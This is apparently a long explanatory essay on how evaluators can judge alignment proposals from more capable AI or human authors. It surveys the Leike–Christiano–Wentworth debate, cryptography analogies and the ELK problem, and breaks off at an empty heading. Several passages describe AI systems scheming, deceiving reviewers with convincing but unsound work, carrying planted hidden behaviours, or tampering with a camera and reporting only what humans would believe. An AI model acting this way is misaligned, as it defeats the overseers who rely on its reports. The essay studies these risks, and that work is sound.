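# Judging alignment proposals from authors more capable than the evaluators

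## The evaluator's problem

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An alignment proposal is a description of a method for doing this, with supporting arguments and experiments. The evaluator is the person or group that decides whether to accept, fund or deploy a proposal. The evaluator is in an awkward position when the author, who may be a person, a team or an AI system, knows more or reasons better. How well the evaluator can then tell good proposals from bad ones is an open question. It has become a practical one because AI companies have begun to hand parts of alignment research to AI systems.

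In a hypothetical case, an AI company receives an eighty-page proposal for keeping its next model honest. Half of the proposal is a theory of why ordinary training leads models to mislead their users and how a change to the training would remove the cause. The other half reports experiments on small models, in which the new training cut the rate of false statements from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Five reviewers rerun the experiments and get the same numbers. None of them could have come up with the theory, and after a month they still disagree about whether its central concept refers to anything real. The company wants to know whether it can rely on the method for the much stronger system it will train in the spring.

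### Why the company cannot just try it

In most engineering, reviewers would test a proposal by building it and watching how it behaves. AI capabilities researchers work this way when they train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The decisive test for alignment would be to give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it acts against its developers' wishes, but nobody can do that safely. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that researchers must work with proxies. They test models for honesty under controlled conditions, look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, or build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately implanted flaw. Then they have to judge what the results imply for a system that does not exist yet.

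That last step can go wrong even when every measurement is right. Current models often write down their intentions while reasoning, or deceive in obvious ways, so experimenters catch them. A stronger model might do neither. In the invented case, the fall from 20 to 2 per cent could mean that the small models became honest, or that they still lied in ways the test did not detect.

Other sciences recover from such mistakes because later results expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. Being wrong about the aether did little harm in the meantime, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that an overoptimistic assessment of an AI system would lead to its deployment before anyone found the error.

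Developers do get some feedback from the models they already have. Jan Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that fairly simple changes to training reduced one kind of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models to essentially zero in tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leike, who works at Anthropic, also calls this alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. So trial and error works on today's systems, and the reviewers' difficulty is the gap between those systems and the one due in the spring.

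### Knowledge, time and ability

The capability gap is the amount by which the author's skill or knowledge in the field exceeds the evaluator's. It can come from the evaluator's lack of knowledge, time or ability, each of which has a different remedy.

Reviewers can close a gap in their knowledge by studying, provided that someone has written the knowledge down. They can learn the statistics behind the honesty experiments in a few weeks. The theory is harder to learn. Carlsmith (2025) observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback.

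A reviewer faces a gap in time when they could follow every step but have only an afternoon to review work that took the author a year. In principle, more hours or more reviewers will close the gap. AI authors tend to reopen it because they write faster than people read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this happening with software at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck as the company's model, Claude, wrote more of the code.

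More study or more time will not reliably close a gap in ability. Carlsmith doubts that average workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could judge new string theory research, even with help from AI systems. His example involves knowledge as well as ability, since a few of those workers might become physicists given ten years, but ten years would probably not be enough for most of them. Bowkis and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that the argument for an alignment method might rest on concepts foreign to human thought, or on patterns an AI system has learned from more data than a person could read.

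This kind of gap is mostly still in the future. Leike expects people to understand the work of an AI researcher of roughly human level, since alignment is their own field. His expectation is hard to apply in a particular case because reviewers often cannot tell why they are stuck. The five reviewers who are stuck after a month may need another month or a course in some branch of mathematics, or they may never understand the theory. The theory may also be confused, which would feel much the same to them.

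### Two ways of being wrong

A proposal is sound if the method would do what its author claims on the systems it is meant for, whether or not anyone can show this. Full verification would settle whether a proposal is sound without leaving anything to judgement. Without it, the evaluator relies on cues, which are observable features that are more common in sound proposals than in unsound ones but don't guarantee soundness. One cue is that reviewers got the same numbers when they reran the experiments.

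An evaluator who relies on cues will sometimes approve an unsound proposal (a false acceptance) and sometimes reject a sound one (a false rejection). After a false rejection, the company knows it still lacks a method. It loses time, which may be a serious loss if competitors do not wait. After a false acceptance, it trains the stronger system, believing that the problem is solved.

Statisticians describe the same trade-off in terms of precision, the share of accepted proposals that are sound, and recall, the share of sound proposals that the evaluator accepts. Leike holds that precision matters much more than recall here, because computing power can make up for poor recall. An evaluator who has turned down good proposals from an AI system can ask it for more.

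Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. A lenient panel accepts 9 of the sound proposals and 5 per cent of the unsound ones, or about 50. Its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is about 15 per cent, because only 9 of its 59 acceptances are sound. A strict panel accepts 2 sound proposals and 1 unsound one, which gives it a recall of 20 per cent and a precision of 67 per cent. If the system writes 5,000 proposals of the same quality, the strict panel accepts 10 sound ones, more than the lenient panel accepted from the original 1,000, and its precision is unchanged. The lenient panel's precision stays at about 15 per cent however many proposals the system writes, because its unsound acceptances grow as fast as its sound ones.

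The argument assumes an author who can easily make another thousand attempts, so it is weaker for proposals from human teams. It also assumes that the strict panel's false rejections are roughly random. If the panel rejects every proposal that rests on an unfamiliar concept, and every sound proposal rests on one, its recall is zero and no amount of computing power will help. A precision of 67 per cent would still be alarming when the decision is whether to rely on a method for a dangerous system. Leike himself thinks it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal, though he does not rule it out for the first AI systems that do useful alignment research.

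### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some parts of a proposal are much easier to judge than others. Bowkis and colleagues borrow Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which they treat as two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

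Writing the code for an honesty experiment and raising a score called "performance gap recovered" are both crisp tasks in alignment research. People can agree on whether the score went up even if they disagree about what it is worth. The score is used in experiments where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75 per cent with the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the gap.

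The fuzzy tasks include judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one, and combining many results into a single estimate of how safe a system is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new system is safe. Together they are strongly reassuring if they are treated as independent. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI systems work, they could all be wrong together, and someone has to judge how likely that is.

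Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can say whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to define what makes the answer right. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gives the example of deciding whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI system. He says such questions are not too hard for now and developers can pay people to answer them, but that this will eventually stop being true. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because asking more people does not correct the error.

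Carlsmith similarly divides research into three kinds. In some research, the evaluator only checks whether a number improved. In "normal science", where he includes mathematics, the evaluator asks whether a result is interesting or a hypothesis fits the data, and has established ways of finding out. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, the evaluator can do little except think about the question, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. The eighty-page proposal contains all three: the drop to 2 per cent, the claim that the new training caused it, and the theory meant to show that the result extends to the stronger system. The company's decision depends most on that theory, which is the part its reviewers are worst at judging.

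### Handing the research to AI systems

The evaluator's problem is pressing because of a plan that Leike (2022) set out in *A minimal viable product for alignment* while he was at OpenAI. People would build an "alignment MVP", an AI system just aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems, instead of solving alignment once and for all. The term comes from business, where a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is of any use. The evaluator's problem would matter less if strong proposals arrived once every few years from well-known researchers.

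Leike begins his case for the plan by arguing that his field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organisation turn computing power into progress. The system would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also would not need perfect alignment or access to the open internet, as long as it sometimes produced helpful ideas. Leike relies on people to pick out the good ones, claiming that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with it. He asks what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. The main drawback he concedes is that a system very similar to the alignment MVP might speed up AI development more than alignment.

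OpenAI took up the idea in 2023. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, discusses a new team that had four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

Carlsmith argues that people lose nothing by aiming for an alignment MVP, for which he sets the bar at the level of top human experts. Building a safe AI researcher of that level is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the researcher, and could still build the superintelligence with its help. People who could not build a safe superintelligence unaided may also be able to do so this way. The argument seems right, but it only covers what people are able to build, and they also have to know when they have built it. On this point, Leike says that if people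 cannot judge alignment proposals even with AI help, good proposals from human authors will go unadopted too.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain. People and a first AI system do the research needed to align a slightly stronger second one. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the second system is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the second system joins the researchers studying the third. The hope is that each step is small enough for the available researchers to handle. As the chain lengthens, the human researchers become more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. If they accept a system by mistake, that system will help write the safety case for its successor.

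Researchers disagree about whether the plan needs AI systems that are good at fuzzy tasks. Leike admits that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, but thinks automated research can get a long way without them because researchers can now measure progress in several areas of alignment. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that work that looks crisp is full of judgement calls. For example, an AI system that tests another for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Leike accepts there are many such calls but thinks most of them matter little. He may well be right about most of them, but the judgement that a stronger system is safe to deploy is the hardest to treat as unimportant.

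AI companies say they have already made progress towards automating research. Leike wrote in early 2026 that Claude was writing almost all the research code for Anthropic's alignment researchers, running standard experiments mostly on its own and reading most of the transcripts, and that it had passed the team's interview in research brainstorming. Later statements concern AI research in general. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in an amendment to its prospectus filed on 10 November, the company declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Anthropic based this on the models it expects and its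 overall rate of progress. Its report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, puts that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. OpenAI, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, claims "strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

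Outsiders have had one close look at such claims. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. By The Indian Express' account, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, with human researchers still in control and AI largely assisting them. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help others go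 faster.

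## Whether recognising a good proposal is easier than producing one

The plan to hand alignment research to AI systems depends on Leike's claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with it. If he is right, the five reviewers may be able to judge the eighty-page proposal even though none of them could have written it. The claim is clearest in computer science, where "quick to check" has a precise definition.

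### A puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check

Finding a selection of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 92 that adds up to exactly 200 is harder than checking one. A solver who tries every selection may have to go through all 2⁸, or 256, while someone given the answer "14, 41, 66 and 79" can confirm it with three additions. Every extra number on the list doubles the number of selections. With 60 numbers there are about 10¹⁸, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need some 36 years to get through them, but checking a proposed answer would still take at most 59 additions. There are faster methods than trying everything, but if the numbers themselves are long, the work grows exponentially with the length of the list in every known method.

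Computer scientists call this the subset-sum problem. It belongs to a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them quick to check but slow to solve, but nobody has proved this.

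A wrong answer to the puzzle always fails the check, however clever the person who proposed it, so someone with a calculator could safely accept answers from a superintelligence. But the definition of NP guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". No selection from the eight numbers adds up to 100, and for long lists nobody knows a way to give a short proof of such a claim in every case. "This alignment method has no fatal flaw" looks more like the claim that no selection adds up to 100 than the claim that some selection adds up to 200.

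### The argument for easy checking

Leike makes the argument together with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. It goes roughly like this:

1. In most fields, judging a piece of work takes much less time and skill than producing it.
2. Alignment research resembles those fields.
3. So people can supervise alignment research that they could not have done themselves.

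Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) supports the premise that recognising good work is easier than producing it, first with the complexity class NP and then with everyday examples. Football crowds can tell who is playing well. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike adds that if they couldn't, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know they were good. People who could never build a smartphone can say which of two they prefer, and employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. Christiano gives the examples of peer review and fraud detection, where investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

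The one example with numbers comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which had separate committees review the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours combined. The committees nevertheless agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, which he calls "incredibly high". But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Reviewers who share a blind spot can also agree and be wrong. Leike concludes only that checking is easier than producing for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

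He also lists exceptions. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement works or even contains what the label claims, and the market is full of bad ones. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The exception closest to alignment is Leike's example of code that reviewers dare not run because it might contain a trojan or break out of its container. He thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. Reviewers of an alignment proposal also can't safely run the decisive test.

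The second premise has less support. Leike says his examples point strongly towards alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce, but don't imply it. In a 2022 online discussion of Leike's plan, Christiano placed alignment somewhere between fields like mathematics and physics, where he sees a massive gap between recognising good work and producing it, and fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He added that the gap probably differs a lot between strands of alignment research. So a reviewer can't establish that a particular proposal is easier to evaluate than to produce by pointing to football or smartphones.

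### Leike's strong and weak claims

In the same discussion, Leike separated two claims that people tend to confuse. The strong one is that people without help can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Leike thinks this is probably false. If it were true, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model to produce what human raters prefer, would in principle be enough. Developers would train the alignment MVP on people's verdicts, and a high score would mean a good proposal.

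His weak claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. He is fairly optimistic about this claim, because an AI assistant could point out flaws that its users would miss. The claim is also much easier to believe because the evaluators and generators have the same resources.

The weak claim also establishes less, because a team could be far better at judging proposals than at writing them and still approve a bad one every month. The lenient panel in the earlier example had much the same problem. The weak claim supports using AI systems to speed up research, but the company that wants to rely on a method in the spring also needs to know how often its reviewers' approvals are wrong.

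### Wentworth's objection to the NP intuition

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with NP is circular. NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check, so the comparison shows that checking is easier than solving only among problems chosen for being easy to check. He gives a counterexample from outside NP. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

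Christiano replied that the evaluator doesn't need a procedure for every program. An evaluator who asks for a program that stops, and gets one whose behaviour depends on an obscure question in logic, can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The evaluator of an alignment proposal can likewise reject whatever is too hard to follow. This seems a good answer as long as the evaluator can tell when something is obscure. But Wentworth was worried about an author who looks for programs, or proposals, that seem obviously fine and aren't.

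Christiano granted that such tricks exist, but thought that someone could point them out. He argued that it is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. He had looked at entries in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that lay people could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. He asked for examples of a vulnerability that stays hard to recognise even after it is explained. Wentworth answered that he would not expect to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano replied that people can look in fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice can't convince anyone that a program is vulnerable, she can prove it by breaking in.

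The disagreement resembles the difference between 200 and 100 in the puzzle. One demonstration is enough to prove that a security hole exists, but an evaluator who wants to deploy a method needs to know that no holes remain, and no number of confirmed reports will show that. Someone in the discussion objected that finding a problem, fixing it and looking for the next one doesn't tell anybody when to stop. In Christiano's favour, a long search by capable critics that finds nothing is still some evidence that there is no flaw, and its strength depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one. Alice also has fewer ways to prove that an alignment proposal is flawed, because she can't demonstrate its failure on a system that doesn't exist yet.

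### One hard property is enough

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreements with Christiano to one difference in belief. He guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth himself thinks delegation usually goes badly because the person delegating doesn't know what to pay attention to, and that alignment research done by AI would have hidden flaws for the same reason.

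Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's at the Alignment Research Center, objected in the comments that this misrepresents Christiano and that Wentworth switches between two claims. Xu accepted that some properties are hard to check, but thought the post seems to need the much bolder claim that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that one hard-to-check property is enough. If people's survival depends on a system having some property that nobody can check, that blocks the delegation, however easy everything else is. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" carries over to new situations the way people's does.

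The logic is sound, but how much it matters depends on how often methods that pass the checks reviewers can make also have the properties they can't check, and Wentworth doesn't give that number. Suppose a method needs ten properties and reviewers can check nine of them perfectly. If 95 per cent of the methods that pass those nine checks also have the tenth property, reviewers who approve every method that passes will be right 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent have it, their approvals will be wrong 99 per cent of the time.

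Xu's reply was partly about this. He pointed out that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. Developers who catch the simpler kinds learn how likely their training is to produce deception, and can then change the training or study the subtler kinds. The site moderator following the argument guessed that Xu gave this approach a better than 30 per cent chance of working and Wentworth less than 5 per cent. But Xu then said that current understanding was so poor that selecting against visible deception would probably add little, and that he mostly hoped there might not be much deception to begin with. That makes their views sound closer than the moderator's numbers suggest, and neither offered a way to check the tenth property.

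### Refrigerators, chairs and air conditioners

Wentworth uses household products as evidence that checking is hard. He claims that if he picked one of his possessions at random, such as the refrigerator, keyboard or water bottle, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Asked for an example, he described the neck pain he gets from desks and screens at the wrong height. He adjusts his posture without thinking, the pain comes hours later, and the cause takes some work to find.

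He also cites a long argument that he and Christiano had about portable air conditioners. A single-hose model blows hot air out of the window. That air comes from the room, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it and undoes some of the cooling. A buyer standing in front of the machine feels only the cold air. The two men disagreed about how bad the design and its official energy ratings are, and the length of their argument is mild evidence that even simple products are hard to judge.

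Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that the examples address the wrong claim. He and Christiano say that checking is easier than producing, whereas Wentworth argues against the claim that checking is easy. Shah does not much care about unnoticed flaws in his refrigerator unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another reader made the same point with a simpler object, saying he can tell that a water bottle is watertight but has no idea how to make one. Shah also said that neither he nor Christiano thought the air conditioners had much to do with alignment.

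Shah is right about the comparison. Wentworth's possessions are also mostly good enough, which is why he bought them and still uses them. But his examples show that, by default, delegation gets people work that is good in the ways they can check. A chair can hold the buyer's weight on the day of purchase and still hurt their neck for years. Another commenter, an engineer for 45 years, listed technologies such as zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose faults came to light only after people had built and sold them, sometimes decades later. A hidden flaw in a company's alignment method would be much more serious than the flaws shoppers can live with.

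Shah also thinks his case for delegation doesn't depend on checking being easy. He imagines people who have AI systems twice as capable as themselves and must align systems twice as capable again. If they aligned the first systems, those systems will improve their chances of aligning the next ones, whereas if they failed, more research by people alone probably won't save them. This resembles Carlsmith's argument about the alignment MVP and leaves the same gap, which is that people may not know whether they aligned the first systems.

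A reader asked Wentworth whether he still believed that P and NP are different. He said he did, with 85 to 90 per cent confidence, but that most real problems aren't in NP anyway. Returning to his refrigerator example, he said he couldn't write a formal test that a refrigerator passes if and only if it is the best one for him by his long-term values. He couldn't even check a mathematical proof that it was the best, because he wouldn't know whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

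Another commenter thought this stretched the word "problem". Complexity theory does have problems that seem to lie outside NP, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A computer could do that by trying every possibility and keeping count, though it would take too long. But nobody can describe any method, fast or slow, for choosing a refrigerator. If someone could write a formula that scored refrigerators correctly and quickly, the problem would be in P, because a computer could score them all and pick the best.

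If the commenter is right, and he seems to be, complexity theory supports neither Leike's use of NP as evidence about alignment proposals nor Wentworth's argument that they are hard to check because they fall outside NP. The five reviewers have trouble with the theory in the eighty-page proposal because they don't know what test to apply, not because they lack computing power.

### What it took to recognise a good cipher

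Cryptography is a useful comparison because its researchers have spent decades judging designs that may fail without anyone noticing. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, mentioned it in the 2022 discussion of Leike's plan. He was replying to Leike's warning that good proposals might go unadopted, and he expected the opposite problem. He said people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and pointed anyone who doubted this to the history of philosophy or cryptography.

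Christiano saw "basically no question" that good cryptosystems are easier to recognise than to generate. He thought the same of attacks, and of good arguments that a formal definition of security leaves something out. He acknowledged that people often make mistakes with all three, but that doesn't make them any easier to produce.

Wei Dai answered with the example of AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one secret key. He guessed that people had put perhaps 10 per cent as much effort into designing AES as they had already put into learning to recognise a good cipher, which includes discovering all the kinds of attack it must resist. He added that people still can't fully recognise a good cipher, since nobody has proved AES secure. He suggested that if they ever learn how, finding a secure cipher will be trivial compared with the effort that came before.

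The 10 per cent is a guess, not based on a count of hours, but the history of DES, the American standard before AES, is consistent with the general claim. Its designers apparently already knew about differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form. They seem not to have known about linear cryptanalysis, another powerful attack, which researchers discovered only in 1993, according to Communications of the ACM. DES had by then been in use for over fifteen years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?*, the encryption methods that now protect internet payments and state secrets likewise "seem secure but could conceivably fail at any moment".

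A recent case partly supports each of them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a weakened form of AES that its researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. The full cipher scrambles a message in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. Cryptographers study such versions to see how much safety margin the full cipher has (The Hacker News, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, compares the attack with a 2013 one that it treats as the previous best. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that the new attack is about 200 to 800 times faster. It has no practical use, because it still requires the encrypted versions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

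That also means no one can run the attack in full, so the researchers checked it in pieces. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* reports that they ran a complete attack on a toy cipher with a very short key. On the full-size seven-round version, they skipped the two steps that no computer could carry out and recovered all 50 keys they had planted. So people could largely confirm an attack that none of them had found in the previous thirteen years, as Christiano would expect. But cryptographers had studied AES for a quarter of a century without seeing this weakness, and they don't know how many others remain.

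Christiano and Wei Dai could both be right, because Christiano asks how hard it is to recognise a good cipher with the tools the field now has, while Wei Dai includes the effort of developing those tools. Alignment researchers have few such tools so far, and would have to develop them before they had the advantage Christiano describes. Christiano might reply that AI systems can help with this work too, since he thinks good formal definitions are also easier to recognise than to come up with. Wei Dai also thought that alignment was harder than cryptography, and that philosophy was perhaps a better analogy.

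### Two comparisons that people confuse

Much of the dispute arises because people use "checking is easier than producing" for two different comparisons. Some compare a person's ability to check proposals with the same person's ability to produce them, while others compare a weak evaluator's ability to check a proposal with a strong author's ability to convince that evaluator.

Suppose a reviewer needs 12 hours to review a paper that would take her 1,000 hours to write. Measured in hours, reviewing is about 80 times easier for her than writing. Now suppose the author is much more capable, and could write a sound paper in 500 hours or an unsound one that would pass her review in 50. The factor of 80 is still correct, but it doesn't help her work out which paper she has received. For that, she would need to know how much less time the unsound paper takes the author, and whether that difference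 matters to the author.

In the subset-sum puzzle the second comparison doesn't matter, because no wrong answer can pass the check. Research has no such check, and Leike's examples mostly concern the first comparison. NeurIPS reviewers are the authors' peers, and footballers can't mislead the crowd about the score. Leike acknowledges in a caveat that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. For instance, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code.

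Wentworth had the second comparison in mind when he wrote in 2022 that evaluation isn't easier than generation if the author is optimising for the reviewer's approval. He argued that convincing documents vastly outnumber documents that are both convincing and correct. Christiano took him to be saying that better evaluation doesn't help until it is nearly perfect, which Christiano thought was obviously wrong, and Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. The claim does seem too strong. A reviewer who catches more errors makes deception harder even if she never catches all of them, and at some point honest work becomes the easier way to pass.

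Leike's weak claim is meant to restore the first comparison, in which the author and the evaluator are equally capable. If the evaluator has help from an AI that is about as capable as the AI author, checking a proposal should again be easier than producing one. But the help has to be trustworthy, or at least give criticisms that the evaluator can check.

Christiano said that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when the review is short. If the review is long and critics about as well informed as the author can point out holes, he expected good work to become easier than fooling people fairly soon, though how soon would depend on the kind of work. The five reviewers have had a month, which is long for peer review, but none of them is as well informed as the author.

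## What counts as progress when nobody has the solution

Better critics would help the five reviewers only if the reviewers knew what to look for, and nobody has yet seen a solution to alignment. Plato described the general difficulty in *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how he can search for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it.

The standard reply is that people can know the conditions an answer must meet without knowing the answer. In Plato's *Meno*, for example, Socrates asks an enslaved boy to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy doesn't know how, but he knows the new square must cover eight square feet. He suggests sides of four feet and then three, and can see that both are wrong because they give areas of 16 and 9 square feet. Socrates takes the boy's eventual success as evidence that his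 soul remembers the answer from before birth, but the boy only needed to know what area he was aiming for.

Alignment researchers have nothing as exact as eight square feet. They can state some conditions, but they don't know whether the list is complete and they disagree about which conditions matter most. As a result, they use at least four standards of progress. A proposal may count as progress because it:

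- removes a known counterexample, which is a described situation in which earlier proposals fail
- addresses the difficulty that the evaluator thinks is central
- gives a formulation of some important concept that stays correct under heavy optimisation
- fails in a way that teaches something.

### A diamond and a camera

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) shows how these standards differ. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduce it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond and has so many moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. The system includes a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People can't follow the complicated sequences, but they can say whether they like the predicted video, so the system searches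 for actions whose predicted video they would like.

Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. The task is to train a model to report such facts.

The natural proposal is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, for instance because a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't judge. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers this plausible at first sight, since the easiest way to answer may be to translate what the predictor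 has already worked out.

In their counterexample, the reporter learns to be a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe, instead of a "direct translator", which reports what the predictor has worked out about the vault. The person is right in every training case, so both reporters get full marks. They differ only when the tampering is invisible, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. More careful training data doesn't solve this. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that a list of answers without mistakes gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true. A list with mistakes would favour the human simulator.

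The honesty method in the eighty-page proposal could have the same flaw. If a model tells reviewers what they would believe anyway, they cannot catch its false statements, so the measured rate of false statements would fall whether or not the model had become honest.

The counterexample assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with a different one, so it doesn't show that the natural proposal would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to be messier, but they want a training strategy that works in the worst case, however unlikely. In their method, a "builder" suggests a strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. They aim for a strategy that nobody can break despite trying hard. This standard will reject some methods that would have worked, as the strict panel did.

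### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, turned the game into a contest and published the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Entrants could win without solving ELK. A strategy could earn $5,000 if it handled every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would have to assume something new about the world to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that the organisers hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

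The rules listed nine features of a hard case. One was that the tampering replaces the camera's view with a simulation so convincing that no later action reveals anything wrong. Another was that the invisible tampering has nothing in common with the visible kind that a person could understand, so a reporter can't learn about one from the other. An entry had to work when all nine features were present, or explain why some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other. The organisers could test entries against these features even though they couldn't describe the solution.

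The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the organisers judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, according to *ELK prize results*, they had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize. Most entries explored approaches the organisers had already thought of, and the results are arranged by the counterexamples to each family of proposals. The organisers also acknowledged that they had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and no doubt made plenty of mistakes.

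ELK still seems to be unsolved. Its authors were optimistic that within a year they would either be much closer to a solution or understand much better what makes the problem difficult. The Alignment Research Center later released a paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", roughly the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, and called this open problem central to its approach to ELK. Longterm Wiki, a site that summarises AI safety topics, reports limited progress after more than three years and no use of the research in products. That assessment is second-hand, but it is consistent with the Center's shift from ELK itself to a more basic problem.

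### Removing a counterexample

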